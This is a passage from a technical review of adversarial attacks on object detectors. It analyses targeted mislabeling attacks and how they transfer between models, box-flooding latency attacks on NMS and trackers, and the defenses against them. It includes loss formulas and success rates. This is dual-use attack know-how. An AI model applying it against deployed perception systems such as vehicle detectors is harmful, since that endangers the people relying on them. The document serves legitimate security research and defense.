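If often only part of a label change transfers to the victim, failed mislabeling attacks should cause other errors more often than they leave the detector's output unchanged. Cai and colleagues show several examples of such errors, using Faster R-CNN as the surrogate and RetinaNet as the victim. An attack meant to turn a sofa into a bicycle made the sofa disappear, and one meant to turn a dog into a boat made both the dog and a nearby cat disappear. They call this the vanishing effect and saw it more often at smaller perturbation budgets, which makes sense if a weak perturbation can remove the old label without establishing the new one. Chow and colleagues tried to create buses and got extra objects instead, which fits the same pattern. However, these are selected photographs, and a proper test would count how often each kind of error occurs.

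The explanation also predicts that labels close to the true one transfer better than distant ones. Zhao and colleagues tested something similar on classifiers by choosing targets by their rank in the prediction for the clean image. With the logit loss, attacks aimed at the second-ranked class transferred 83.8% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the 200th and 52.8% for the last of the 1,000 classes. With cross-entropy, success fell from 89.9% for the second-ranked class to 25.1% for the last. But a high-ranked class also starts with a higher score, so the attack doesn't have to raise it as much. The trend would therefore appear even if the direction toward each wrong class were identical in every model.

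The evidence for detectors is anecdotal and mixed. When Cai and colleagues tried to turn a horse into a cat, RetinaNet detected a sheep, which looks more like a horse than a cat does. But in Chow and colleagues' photograph, only the attack aimed at the less plausible label caused any error on SSD512. If the prediction holds, the labels that transfer most easily will often be the least useful to an attacker, since a car should brake for a truck whether its detector labels it a truck or a bus.

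## The case that better attacks make targeted mislabeling transfer

Targeted attacks between image classifiers went from almost never transferring to transferring about 80% of the time, mostly because attackers improved their methods. Mislabeling attacks on detectors may also have failed to transfer because their methods were weak. On this view, the conditions that a label change has to meet make transfer harder but not impossible, and a well-optimized attack should transfer.

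Four attacks published between 2022 and 2024 test this view. All take signed gradient steps on the detectors' training losses, as TOG does, but they differ in which labels they give to the rest of the scene and how they combine surrogates. Two also query the victim, so their best success rates don't measure transfer alone.

### Changing the neighbours as well

Suppose an attacker wants a detector to report a bird as a table. If the perturbation changes only that bird's label, the table appears among birds, which is unusual. In *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, Cai, Xie and colleagues (2022) hypothesized that a false label would transfer better in a scene that suits it. Their attack therefore also changes other objects, called helpers. To support the table, it might relabel a second bird as a chair and add a phantom chair nearby.

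The attacker samples helper labels using co-occurrence counts from the training photographs. If the target label is t, a helper gets label c with probability p(c | t), the share of objects appearing alongside t that belong to class c. In the bird example, p(chair | table) is 0.46. The attack first uses objects already in the scene and, if it needs more, adds phantom ones at the average size and distance for that pair of classes.

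The attack starts with no helpers and adds one at a time, up to five. The attacker runs each new image on the victim detector and stops once the detector outputs the chosen label. This takes up to six queries per image, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that query-based attacks often need, but more than a transfer attacker has.

Cai and colleagues computed the perturbations on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 together, using 500 photographs with two to six objects each. For each photograph they picked one object and a random target label that was absent from the scene. An attempt succeeded if the victim reported the target label in a box whose IoU with the object was above 0.3. These are the success rates on PASCAL VOC at a budget of 10/255:

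| Victim | One object changed | Random helpers | Helpers that suit the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 13.8% | 19.4% | 22.6% |
| Libra R-CNN | 9.2% | 17.4% | 20.4% |
| FoveaBox | 22.2% | 31.6% | 33.6% |
| FreeAnchor | 27.4% | 37.8% | 39.2% |
| DETR | 9.6% | 17.4% | 20.2% |
| Deformable DETR | 23.2% | 36.8% | 39.2% |

Helpers that suit the label raised the average from 17.6% to 29.2%, but helpers with random labels and positions raised it to 26.7%, so plausible context accounts for only about a fifth of the gain. On COCO, it accounts for about half of the gain at the same budget and a fifth at 20/255.

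Much of the remaining gain could come from repeated attempts. The attack without helpers had one chance per image, while the attacks with helpers had up to six. If each attempt independently succeeded 17.6% of the time, at least one of six would succeed 69% of the time. Real attempts on the same image are surely far from independent, so repetition would help less than this, but the observed gain is also much smaller. A fairer comparison would have given the attack without helpers six attempts too, for instance from different random starting points.

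In some photographs, the helpers seemed to complete a change that had only partly transferred. After an attack meant to turn a cow into a sofa, RetinaNet detected nothing there. When the attack also relabeled a person and another cow as chairs, RetinaNet detected a sofa. But this is a selected example, and the second image was also a new attempt.

### Choosing changes that are likely to work

Cai and colleagues next developed a zero-query attack, which gives the attacker a single attempt and no feedback. It relabels several objects at once, using a matrix of success probabilities to choose their new labels.

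To build the matrix M, the attacker tries every possible label change on the surrogate. The entry M(i, j) is the share of attempts that turned an object of class i into class j. PASCAL VOC's 20 classes give 380 changes to measure, and COCO's 80 give 6,320. The attacker also needs a new matrix for each surrogate and each budget, which Cai and colleagues list as a limitation.

Suppose the attacker wants a horse labeled as a bicycle, and the photograph also contains a dog. The attacker lists the labels that appear with bicycles in the training data, such as person, car and chair, and looks them up in the dog's row of the matrix M. If M(dog, person) is 0.9, M(dog, car) is 0.6 and M(dog, chair) is 0.4, the attacker chooses "person" as the dog's new label. The attacker uses the matrix only to find the easiest label changes for the surrounding objects, having already chosen the horse's new label.

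With Faster R-CNN as the surrogate and a budget of 10/255, these were the average success rates on RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN and FoveaBox:

| Attack on PASCAL VOC | Earlier queries | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Change one object | 0 | 16.3% |
| Change every object to labels that occur together | 0 | 23.0% |
| Choose those labels with the matrix | 0 | 26.3% |
| Add helpers one at a time, with feedback | 5 | 40.7% |

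The matrix added about three points, much less than five queries did. The increase from 16.3% to 23.0% is also hard to interpret, because a one-object attack could make the victim output the chosen label and still fail this test's separate context check.

Even so, a single attempt with one surrogate produced the chosen label on 23% to 28% of the VOC photographs, depending on the victim, and on 16% to 25% of the COCO photographs. Random wrong labels would match the chosen label far less often, so some of the intended effect transfers.

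A larger budget helped only up to a point. At 30/255, the matrix version succeeded 93% of the time on the surrogate, Faster R-CNN, and 53% of the time on average on the three victims. At 50/255, the victim average rose only to 57%. If success on the surrogate measures how well an attack is optimized, this result counts against the view that low transfer only reflects poor optimization. But that may be the wrong measure, because targeted attacks between classifiers kept improving with more steps and random resizing, and this attack used at most 50 plain gradient steps.

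The label changes that did transfer were also fragile at 10/255. Saving the attacked images as JPEGs at quality 95, which is very mild compression, cut the average from 26.3% to 17.4%. At 30/255, it fell only from 53% to 49%.

### A loss sixty times too large

An attacker can also compute one perturbation on several surrogates, hoping that whatever fools all of them will fool an unseen detector. With classifiers, attackers can simply add up the losses, because the models all use cross-entropy and give losses of similar size. Detectors' losses have different terms and very different sizes. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) found that YOLOv3's loss in targeted attacks was nearly 60 times Faster R-CNN's.

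When they simply added the two losses, YOLOv3's dominated. At 10/255, the attack produced the chosen label 91.5% of the time on YOLOv3 but only 27.9% of the time on Faster R-CNN, although it had full access to both. To correct this, they multiply each surrogate's loss Lᵢ by a weight:

αᵢ = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N) / (N · Lᵢ)

Here N is the number of surrogates, and the attacker recalculates the weights for each image and target. If YOLOv3's loss is 60 and Faster R-CNN's is 1, the weights are 61 / (2 × 60) = 0.51 for YOLOv3 and 61 / (2 × 1) = 30.5 for Faster R-CNN, so each weighted loss is 30.5. The correction is rough because losses of equal size can have gradients of very different sizes, but it raised the success rate on Faster R-CNN to 71.1%, while the rate on YOLOv3 fell only to 85.7%.

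The effect on unseen detectors was just as large. These are the results on PASCAL VOC at 10/255, with the same IoU rule as in the helper experiment:

| Victim | Faster R-CNN alone | Unbalanced pair | Balanced pair | Balanced pair, tuned with five queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 31.3% | 11.6% | 30.9% | 53.2% |
| Libra R-CNN | 31.2% | 9.2% | 33.4% | 56.6% |
| FoveaBox | 29.8% | 9.0% | 27.2% | 47.2% |
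| FreeAnchor | 40.4% | 13.4% | 36.0% | 57.4% |
| DETR | 10.6% | 5.6% | 12.2% | 29.0% |

Balancing nearly tripled the average, from 9.8% to 27.9%, without any queries. The victims, budget and surrogates stayed the same, so this is the clearest evidence that a badly built attack can make mislabeling look much less transferable than it is.

The problem also occurs with Deformable DETR. When Cai and colleagues used it in place of YOLOv3 and doubled the budget, balancing raised the average from 9.0% to 41.4%.

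However, Faster R-CNN alone did as well as the balanced pair, averaging 28.7%. Balancing therefore mostly recovered the success rate lost by adding YOLOv3 with the wrong weight, and the second surrogate didn't visibly improve pure transfer. The single-surrogate results also don't fit the paper's premise that targeted attacks from one surrogate rarely succeed.

The balanced pair also matches the context-aware attack, which used queries and averaged 27.2% on the same five victims. That attack used the same two surrogates but gave Faster R-CNN only four times YOLOv3's weight, so better weighting achieved about as much as the helpers and queries combined.

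The attack in the table's last column requires feedback from the victim. The attacker tries the balanced image on the victim, and if it fails, raises or lowers one surrogate's weight, computes a new image and tries again. Each round keeps the weight that gives the lowest loss on the victim. Computing that loss doesn't require the victim's gradients, but it does require more than a list of final detections, so Yahn and colleagues class the attack as victim-based. The attack also gets several attempts per image, so the increase from 27.9% to 48.7% reflects both better weights and extra attempts. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds.

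On COCO at the same budget, the balanced pair succeeded on 5% to 24% of images without queries and the tuned pair on 15% to 42%. COCO has four times as many labels, which probably makes the average target harder to reach.

Adding more surrogates raised the tuned results further, to between 53% and 78% success on VOC with five surrogates and five queries. Cai and colleagues give no zero-query results for these larger detector ensembles, so the improvement may depend on the queries. In their tests on segmentation models, which label every pixel, going from one to five surrogates raised the average share of pixels with the chosen label from 23% to 36% without queries.

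All five segmentation surrogates used a ResNet-50 backbone. When the five-surrogate attack was tried on four other victims with quite different backbones, one victim gave the chosen label to 39% of pixels and the other three gave it to 3% to 8%. A larger ensemble may therefore help little if its members resemble one another but not the victim.

### How much of the surrogate's success carries over

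The VOC results allow a more direct comparison of the two views. If low transfer comes from poor optimization, improving the attack on Faster R-CNN should improve it on other detectors. It does, almost in proportion:

| Attack without queries, at 10/255 | Success on Faster R-CNN | Average on five victims | Average as a share of Faster R-CNN's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced pair | 27.9% | 9.8% | 35% |
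| One object changed, weight ratio of four | 40.0% | 16.4% | 41% |
| Balanced pair | 71.1% | 27.9% | 39% |
| Faster R-CNN alone | 74.7% | 28.7% | 38% |

Success on Faster R-CNN varies by a factor of almost three, but the average success on the victims stays between 35% and 41% of the Faster R-CNN rate. Better optimization produced more label changes, but each change was not much more likely to transfer. The structural obstacles discussed earlier, such as disagreement about wrong labels and different ways of placing boxes, could explain the remaining losses.

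That share also depends on the size of the perturbation. For the balanced pair, it rises to 52% at 20/255 and 56% at 30/255, where the victims' average reaches 48%. A larger perturbation can move the victim's scores further past the threshold even when it barely improves the result on the surrogate any more.

### Copying labels from a similar photograph

The context-aware attack chooses helpers by which classes appear together. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GLOW*, also consider where objects appear and how large they are. Suppose the attacker wants a large box at the side of a kitchen photograph labeled "refrigerator". GLOW searches the training photographs that contain a refrigerator and scores each one as follows:

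s = s₁ − 0.5 · s₂

The first term measures how well the refrigerator in that photograph overlaps the chosen box. The second measures how badly the other boxes in the two photographs match after GLOW has paired them as well as possible. GLOW takes the photograph with the highest score, copies its labels onto the remaining boxes, and then computes the perturbation with TOG.

Bao and colleagues tested distant, middling and close target labels, ranked by how similar their names are in meaning to the objects in the scene. They computed attacks on Faster R-CNN and tried them on DETR without queries. These are the success rates on COCO at a budget of 30/255:

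| Labels for the other objects | Distant target | Middling target | Close target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 8% | 16% | 23% |
| Random | 12% | 21% | 27% |
| Context-aware helpers | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| Copied from a similar photograph (GLOW) | 21% | 30% | 35% |
| The target label on every object | 21% | 34% | 38% |

GLOW did better than changing one object, but the much cruder plan of giving every object the target label did at least as well as GLOW and needs no model of the scene. On PASCAL VOC, with Faster R-CNN and YOLO as surrogates and RetinaNet as the victim, GLOW and the cruder plan were within two points of each other for every kind of target.

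As in the zero-query test, an attack counted as a success only if it passed a check that rejects labels that never occur together. The plan that gives every object the same label passes easily if it works on all of them, which helps explain its high score. Repeating the target's features across the image might also help them transfer, as it did in the Everywhere attack on classifiers.

GLOW has a clearer advantage when the full set of detections must also resemble the layout of a real photograph, but few black-box attacks pass that test. GLOW passed it 2% to 4% of the time on COCO and 5% to 18% on VOC. It also had little success relabeling two objects at once. When the attacker asked for exactly two objects of the target class in plausible places, GLOW succeeded 2% to 4% of the time on DETR.

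The comparison of distant and close labels is more informative for the dispute about transfer, because distant labels lowered success proportionally more on the victim than on the surrogate. At a smaller budget of 10/255, Bao and colleagues report that the plan with one label everywhere succeeded on the surrogate, Faster R-CNN, 58% of the time for distant targets and 72% for close ones, a ratio of about four fifths. On the victim, DETR, the rates were 9% and 20%, a ratio of less than half.

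This is expected if detectors disagree more about distant labels than close ones, and it is better evidence than the single photographs available before. The check for odd combinations may exaggerate the effect, because a distant label is more likely to clash with any original object that DETR still detects. GLOW succeeded on DETR only 7% to 17% of the time at this budget, so transfer remained difficult even with the whole scene planned.

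### A new label beside the old one

All of these success rates may overstate how often a label changed. In the context-aware and ensemble experiments, an attempt succeeded if the target label appeared in a box with an IoU above 0.3, even if the original label remained. If the victim detector labels the same pedestrian as both a person and a dog, the attack counts as a success even though the detector still detects the pedestrian correctly.

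Such a result is closer to fabrication than to mislabeling. It also happened in the earlier example of a partly transferred attack on YOLOv3, where both the "person" box and the "dog" box survived. Under the 0.3 rule, that would count as successful mislabeling, even though an attacker who needs a stop sign to go unrecognized would have failed.

The low overlap threshold makes such cases easier to produce. A box 50 pixels wide can be shifted sideways by 26 pixels, more than half its width, and still have an IoU above 0.3 with the original. At the more common threshold of 0.5, the largest shift is 16 pixels. A smaller false object can also pass the 0.3 threshold if it lies entirely inside the original box and covers just over 30% of it.

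Chow and colleagues' formula for mislabeling also doesn't account for whether the original label remains, so this problem isn't unique to the newer attacks. The context check in the zero-query and GLOW experiments catches some leftover labels. A leftover "stop sign" beside a new "boat" would fail the check if those labels never occurred together in training. But people appear with most other classes, so the check would rarely catch a leftover "person".

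In some published examples, the attack does replace the original label, as when a bicycle's box changes to "train". But none of the four papers counts how often the original label survives. A better test would count separately how often the victim replaced the original label with the chosen one, reported both, stopped detecting the object or reported a third label. Without those counts, the 12% to 36% for the balanced pair is best read as how often the chosen label appeared near the object. The rate of true mislabeling could be noticeably lower.

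### Shared training data and newer attacks

Every detector in these experiments, surrogate or victim, was trained on COCO, even when the test photographs came from PASCAL VOC. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) criticizes such overlap in training data across the literature on transfer attacks, arguing that it makes attacks look stronger than they would be against a truly unknown model. The overlap is realistic if the victim is a public detector trained on COCO, but much less so if a company trained the detector on its own driving footage, in which case a chosen label may transfer less often.

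Work from 2025 doesn't settle whether better attacks can close the gap. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) compares attacks that repeatedly query the victim, often more than 100 times per image. Under the same tight limit on total distortion, they removed a detection in 1.9% to 4.4% of attempts but changed its label in at most 0.6%. Even with feedback from the victim, changing a label was harder than removing a detection. However, both rates are so low that the comparison is weak, and it doesn't involve transfer.

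Visible disguises have done much better. *ComplicitSplat* (2025) uses camouflage in a 3D scene to make a stop sign look like a clock or a soccer ball. Across six detectors, including DETR and Faster R-CNN, the clock disguise succeeded in 48% to 84% of the views in which the detector recognized the ordinary sign, and the soccer ball disguise succeeded in 20% to 52%. Like a projected stop sign, such a disguise can contain recognizable features of another object, so its success is weak evidence that a faint perturbation can make a detector assign a chosen label.

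The optimization view's prediction for faint perturbations is still untested. All four mislabeling attacks lower the detectors' ordinary training losses, and none combines the long runs, random resizing and logit loss that raised targeted transfer between classifiers. If that combination raised success on unseen detectors well above 40% of the surrogate's rate at a budget of 10/255, with the original labels gone, it would be strong evidence that poor optimization also causes the remaining drop in success on unseen detectors.

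## Flooding non-maximum suppression with boxes

A box-flooding attack is fabrication on a much larger scale, and its success is measured by how many milliseconds it adds to processing. It needs far less precision than targeted mislabeling because the labels and positions of the extra boxes hardly matter. The attack still works when NMS deletes most of the boxes, because sorting through them causes the delay.

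The attack therefore transfers only if the victim produces the extra boxes and runs late because of them. A victim on a fast processor may produce the boxes and still finish on time.

### Why more boxes take more time

NMS compares boxes in pairs. Suppose n boxes of one class pass the threshold and none of them overlap. NMS compares the highest-scoring box with the other n − 1, deletes nothing, then compares the next box with the remaining n − 2, and so on:

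(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1) / 2

Comparing every pair of boxes takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and 49,995,000 for 10,000 boxes, so a hundred times as many boxes means about ten thousand times as much work.

Overlap reduces the number of comparisons if NMS works through the boxes one at a time. If all 10,000 boxes lay on the same car, the first round of 9,999 comparisons would delete all but one. Common GPU implementations lose most of this benefit because they compute the overlap of every pair before deleting any boxes. In *Overload*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) timed NMS on synthetic boxes using an Nvidia Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and cameras. For the same number of input boxes, NMS took only about twice as long when every box survived as when all the boxes coincided.

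Some versions of NMS handle each class separately. In these versions, 10,000 boxes spread evenly over COCO's 80 classes need only 620,000 comparisons, so an attacker can force more comparisons by giving every box the same label. Other versions process all classes together, so the mix of labels doesn't matter.

Fast hardware makes the attack less effective because a GPU makes many comparisons at once, and the fixed overhead for each image makes a small amount of extra work less noticeable. Of Chen and colleagues' attacked images, the one processed fastest on the Jetson NX had 4,098 boxes going into NMS and took 18.7 milliseconds (ms) in total, only slightly more than the 16.4 ms for a typical clean image. An image with about 24,000 boxes took 218 ms.

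The detector's design also limits how many boxes an attack can send to NMS. For a 640 by 640 image, YOLOv5 produces 25,200 candidate boxes and YOLOv8 produces 8,400. If every candidate passed the threshold, YOLOv5 would need about 318 million comparisons and YOLOv8 about 35 million. A software cap can lower this limit. If at most 1,000 boxes enter NMS, it makes no more than 499,500 comparisons.

### Three losses for making boxes

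Wang, Li and colleagues designed Daedalus (2019), the earliest of the three main attacks, mainly to fill the detector's final output with false boxes rather than to slow the detector. Its loss raises the boxes' confidence, shrinks them, and reduces the overlap between them so that NMS keeps them. For example, two boxes 50 pixels square and 10 pixels apart have an IoU of 0.67, so NMS with a limit of 0.45 deletes one. If the attack shrinks both to 20 pixels square around the same centres, their IoU falls to 0.33 and NMS keeps both.

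Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, aimed at delay directly. They computed a single perturbation for all images, which an attacker could add to live video. Its loss has three weighted terms:

L = λ₁ · L_count + λ₂ · L_area + λ₃ · L_keep

L_count measures how far each box below the confidence threshold of 0.25 has to rise to reach it. A box at 0.05 contributes 0.20, one at 0.24 contributes 0.01, and one at 0.60 contributes nothing because it has already passed. L_area is the average area of the boxes that pass. L_keep takes each object the detector found in the clean image, finds the box in the attacked image that overlaps it most, and adds 1 minus their IoU. Lowering L_keep keeps the true detections in place, so an operator who only checks whether the cars are still there may not notice the attack.

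The first and last terms conflict. When Shapira and colleagues dropped L_keep and used a large perturbation, YOLOv5s, the small version of YOLOv5, sent about 19,200 boxes to NMS but found only 18% of the original objects. With L_keep and a smaller perturbation, it sent about 9,000 boxes and found 77%. The second perturbation placed most of its phantom boxes near the sides of the image, away from where objects usually appear in driving photographs.

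*Overload* keeps only the confidence term and raises the sum of F(sᵢ) over all candidate boxes, where sᵢ is box i's confidence and F is an increasing function. With F = log s, the image with the median delay sent 22,273 boxes to NMS and took 167 ms, while with F = −log(1 − s) it sent 10,955 and took 27 ms. TOG's fabrication attack raises the second function for objectness. That function is steepest for boxes that are already confident, so it works for fabricating a single box but is inefficient for flooding NMS with thousands.

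Chen and colleagues also divide the image into a grid and weight the perturbation towards cells that still have room for boxes. This step, which they call spatial attention, typically added about 2,000 boxes or more.

The two groups disagree about whether shrinking boxes is worthwhile. Shapira and colleagues found that the area term made NMS take longer for a similar number of boxes. When Chen and colleagues changed the overlap limit in NMS so that all 24,381 boxes survived instead of about 550, the median time rose only from 200 to 245 ms, and part of that increase came from a larger number of input boxes. Small boxes thus seem to matter much more for an attacker who wants the phantoms to reach later software than for one who only wants to slow NMS.

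Dropping the overlap calculations also makes the attack much faster. Chen and colleagues took about 145 minutes to make ten images one after another with Daedalus, and about 3 minutes to make a batch of 16 with *Overload*.

### Measured delays

These are average times per image, including the detector itself:

| Attack | Hardware | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Sponges on YOLOv5 | Quadro T1000 (laptop GPU) | 24.7 ms | 62.2 ms |
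| Overload on YOLOv5s | Jetson NX (edge device) | 23 ms | 230 ms |
| Overload on YOLOv5s | GTX 1080 Ti (desktop GPU) | 11 ms | 62 ms |
| Overload on YOLOv5s | A10 (data-centre GPU) | 14 ms | 52 ms |
| Overload on YOLOv5s | A100 (data-centre GPU) | 16 ms | 54 ms |

The flood adds 207 ms per image on the Jetson and 38 ms on the A100. The Jetson drops from about 43 frames per second to 4, while the A100 can still process about 18.

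The table is not a fair basis for ranking the two attacks. Chen and colleagues fitted a new perturbation to each image, which is easier than finding one that works on all of them. Shapira and colleagues also limited the perturbation's total size over the image instead of the change to each colour value. For a 640 by 640 image with colour values from 0 to 1, their larger limit would allow a typical change of roughly 16/255 per value.

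Reported slowdowns depend heavily on which stage they cover. In the Phantom Sponges video test, NMS time rose from 3 to 40.5 ms, more than 13 times as long, but the whole frame took only 2.5 times as long. In *Beyond PhantomSponges*, Schoof, Koffas and colleagues refined the area term and increased NMS time on YOLOv5s by up to 550%. That figure also excludes the detector's own running time, so the whole system would slow down by less.

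In a shared system, attacked images also delay clean ones. When Chen and colleagues mixed one attacked image into every four on the Jetson, the average time rose from 23 to 81 ms.

### Box counts that fail to transfer

With full access, flooding is easy, but the flood rarely appears on a second detector. Shapira and colleagues computed a perturbation on YOLOv5s and tried it on two older YOLO versions:

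| Detector | Boxes sent to NMS | NMS time | Original objects still found |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s (surrogate) | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |
| YOLOv3 (victim) | 10 | 2.1 ms | 10% |
| YOLOv4 (victim) | 5 | 2.1 ms | 5% |

On clean images, YOLOv5s sent about 80 boxes to NMS, which took 2.2 ms. The perturbation therefore caused no flood and no delay on either victim. But both victims lost at least 90% of the objects they would otherwise have found, so the failed flooding attack had the effect of a vanishing attack, as expected from the threshold argument for vanishing. The comparison doesn't include random noise of the same size on either victim, though, so some of the losses may come simply from the size of the perturbation.

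Training on several detectors helped only with those detectors. One perturbation trained on all three YOLO versions sent between 11,800 and 14,500 boxes to NMS on each, but this didn't test transfer to an unseen detector. Shapira and colleagues describe a second perturbation as trained on YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, yet it flooded YOLOv4 and YOLOv5s and left YOLOv3 with 10 boxes. They probably meant that it was trained on YOLOv4 and YOLOv5s, in which case this is another failed transfer, to YOLOv3.

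Chen and colleagues found no transfer even between different sizes of YOLOv5, which share a design and training data. They suspect the cause is the way these detectors combine features from several resolutions. A simpler explanation may be the number of boxes required. Ordinary fabrication needs only a few background boxes to cross the threshold, but flooding needs nearly all of them to, so a perturbation that works on only one box in a thousand does not help.

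The detector's scoring also limits how many boxes an attack can produce. On SSD, where class probabilities must add up to 1, *Overload* produced only about 300 to 1,000 boxes even with full access.

Because the box count hardly transfers, researchers have had little chance to test whether the delay does. The closest evidence comes from *Overload*, which tested the same detector on different processors. The flood of boxes carried over, but it added less than a fifth as much delay on the A100 as on the Jetson.

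### Pasting in objects from other photographs

A later attack by the same group, *Steal Now and Attack Later* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), uses no gradients. They run a detector over public photographs and save the objects it recognizes. They paste several of these into each cell of a grid laid over the target image, then query the victim detector to see which cells produce detections. Over many rounds, they fade and recolour the pasted objects until they fit the perturbation budget, and replace any that the victim no longer detects.

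An attack succeeds if the victim reports more than 20 additional objects. These are the success rates on 100 COCO images, with up to 4,000 queries per attack:

| Victim | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 8% | 15% | 42% | 81% |
| FCOS | 5% | 12% | 29% | 49% |
| RetinaNet | 3% | 9% | 22% | 37% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2% | 10% | 21% | 35% |
| DETR | 1% | 7% | 13% | 29% |
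| SSD300 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Google's vision service | 0% | 0% | 11% | 15% |
| Microsoft's Azure vision service | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attack fails completely on Azure because the service discards objects smaller than 5% of the image, and only 20 objects of that size fit in an image without overlapping.

These are not transfer rates in the strict sense, because the attack queries the victim. A variation in which the group collected the objects with YOLOv8 instead of with the victim comes closer to a test of transfer. Success at 32/255 stayed at 29% on DETR and fell only from 49% to 43% on FCOS. Saved objects evidently work across detectors, as other pictures of objects do, but the attacker still needs the victim's outputs to fade them successfully.

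The group measured no delays, and meeting its success rule is weak evidence of them. If an image goes from 10 boxes to 31, NMS makes 465 comparisons instead of 45, which adds negligible processing time. The victim may have many more candidates before NMS than it reports, but an attacker who sees only the final list can't tell. The experiment is therefore evidence that a black-box attack can fabricate many objects, but not that it can slow the detector down. The group puts the average attack at under a dollar, although at Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000 requests, an attack that used all 4,000 queries would cost $6.

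### EVADE and the case against practical delay

In *Latency NMS Attacks* (2025), Monteuuis and colleagues built a framework called EVADE to test whether flooding works under realistic conditions. The attacks did not produce the delays their inventors had claimed and did not transfer to other models, even within the same family. Any delays they caused stayed within the time limits of the software that uses the detections. The researchers conclude that such attacks are "just fantasy" in their current form.

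According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), EVADE's tests covered Daedalus, Phantom Sponges, *Overload* and *Beyond PhantomSponges* on 7 hardware platforms and 15 YOLO models. The universal perturbations also failed on new datasets, even when both datasets contained driving images. All four attacks survived a change of file format, but Gu and colleagues list only *Overload* as also surviving quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs faster on small devices.

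The transfer results agree with what the attacks' inventors found, so that part of the sceptical case is strong. The conclusion about hardware rests on less direct evidence. Monteuuis and colleagues timed NMS on synthetic boxes and calculated how many an attacker would need to exceed limits of 100 to 500 ms, rather than timing every attack on every platform. They concluded that no attack could produce enough boxes to exceed these limits on GPUs. On CPUs, attacks could reach 2 seconds against YOLOv5 but stayed under half a second against YOLOv8, because YOLOv8 produces fewer candidate boxes.

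*Overload*'s median of 218 ms on the Jetson NX is hard to reconcile with the GPU result if the limit is 100 ms. The two tests may differ in hardware or NMS software, and 218 ms would be acceptable under a 500 ms limit. It seems that an attacker who knows the exact detector can cause serious delay on a weak device running an older YOLO version, and that most other combinations have enough spare capacity to handle the extra boxes.

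As one defense in the EVADE tests, Monteuuis and colleagues lowered the number of detections that the software may output from 300 to 10, and the count under attack fell from between 152 and 300 to between 6 and 8. But Gu and colleagues point out that the software applies this limit after NMS. The limit therefore protects whatever receives the detections, but not NMS itself. The software also caps the number of boxes entering NMS, but the cap of 30,000 exceeds the number of candidates YOLOv5 or YOLOv8 can produce, so it never takes effect.

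The sceptics' remaining argument is that detectors are dropping non-maximum suppression (NMS), the step these attacks target. Ultralytics says it removed NMS from YOLO26 partly because the step is slow on small devices and hard to run in parallel.

### TrackFlood moves the overload to the tracker

Removing NMS still leaves the next stage vulnerable to flooding. In many systems, that stage is a tracker, which matches detections to the objects it already follows. It compares every track with every detection, so 10 of each give 100 pairs and 100 of each give 10,000. Finding the best overall matching can take time that grows with the cube of the number of tracks or detections, whichever is larger. Phantom detections that become tracks also stay in memory for some frames, adding work to each one.

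Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, attacked this stage behind three detectors without NMS: YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, a fast relative of DETR with 300 output slots. (Zonghua Gu is also the lead author of the survey that qualifies the EVADE results.) Their loss contains a smooth count of the boxes above the threshold:

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−50 · (cᵢ − 0.25)))

Here cᵢ is the confidence of box i. A box with confidence 0.05 counts as almost 0, one at 0.24 as 0.38, one at 0.26 as 0.62, and one at 0.90 as 1. A second term increases the distance between boxes, because phantoms in separate places become separate tracks. This version worked poorly against RT-DETR, so there the attack pushes every slot towards a confidence of 0.55.

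For each detector, the group computed one perturbation on driving videos and applied it to 593 new frames on a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful relative of the Jetson NX. The detectors' own running time stayed within 1% of normal. This table gives the total time for detection and tracking as a multiple of the clean time, with the share of frames that missed a 33 ms deadline in brackets:

| Detector | Tracker | At 8/255 | At 32/255 |
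|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | ByteTrack | 1.47 (0%) | 6.90 (62%) |
| YOLOv10 | OC-SORT | 2.11 (0%) | 13.54 (100%) |
| YOLO26 | ByteTrack | 1.18 (0%) | 3.10 (0%) |
| YOLO26 | OC-SORT | 1.37 (0%) | 5.09 (72%) |
| RT-DETR | ByteTrack | 1.09 (0%) | 1.90 (26%) |
| RT-DETR | OC-SORT | 1.11 (0%) | 2.19 (78%) |

At 8/255, the budget that most faint-noise attacks use, both trackers slow down but still finish on time. Deadline failures appear in this table only when the perturbation is four times as large. The results therefore support the claim that the overload transfers, but at 8/255 they also support the sceptics, since the hardware can handle the extra load.

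A larger perturbation budget doesn't always produce many more phantom boxes. When the budget rose from 16/255 to 32/255, YOLOv10 went from 65 to 238 detections per frame, but YOLO26 went only from 88 to 98, and its delays barely changed. The slowdown also depends on the scene. In a separate test at 8/255, RT-DETR's tracker took 2.3 times as long on a crowded video and 1.06 times as long on a sparse one.

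*TrackFlood* gives no evidence that its attack transfers between detectors. The attacker knows the model and can alter the pixels between the camera and the detector, for instance through a compromised camera driver. Gu and colleagues describe the perturbation as transferring only in the sense that it works on new frames. Earlier floods transferred poorly between YOLO versions, so there is little reason to assume that this one would do better. Gu and colleagues did not test a sticker or projected pattern on a real camera, though some earlier attacks on detectors with NMS did use projected light.

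### Defenses and the detections they discard

A system can limit the flood before the tracker as well as before NMS. Gu and colleagues tested a cap that passes on only the K highest-scoring detections in each frame. These are the results with ByteTrack at 8/255:

| Detector | Cap | Time relative to clean | Clean detections kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | None | 1.08 | 100% |
| RT-DETR | 20 | 1.06 | 70% |
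| RT-DETR | 10 | 1.01 | 42% |
| YOLO26 | None | 1.17 | 100% |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 1.10 | 95% |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 1.03 | 67% |

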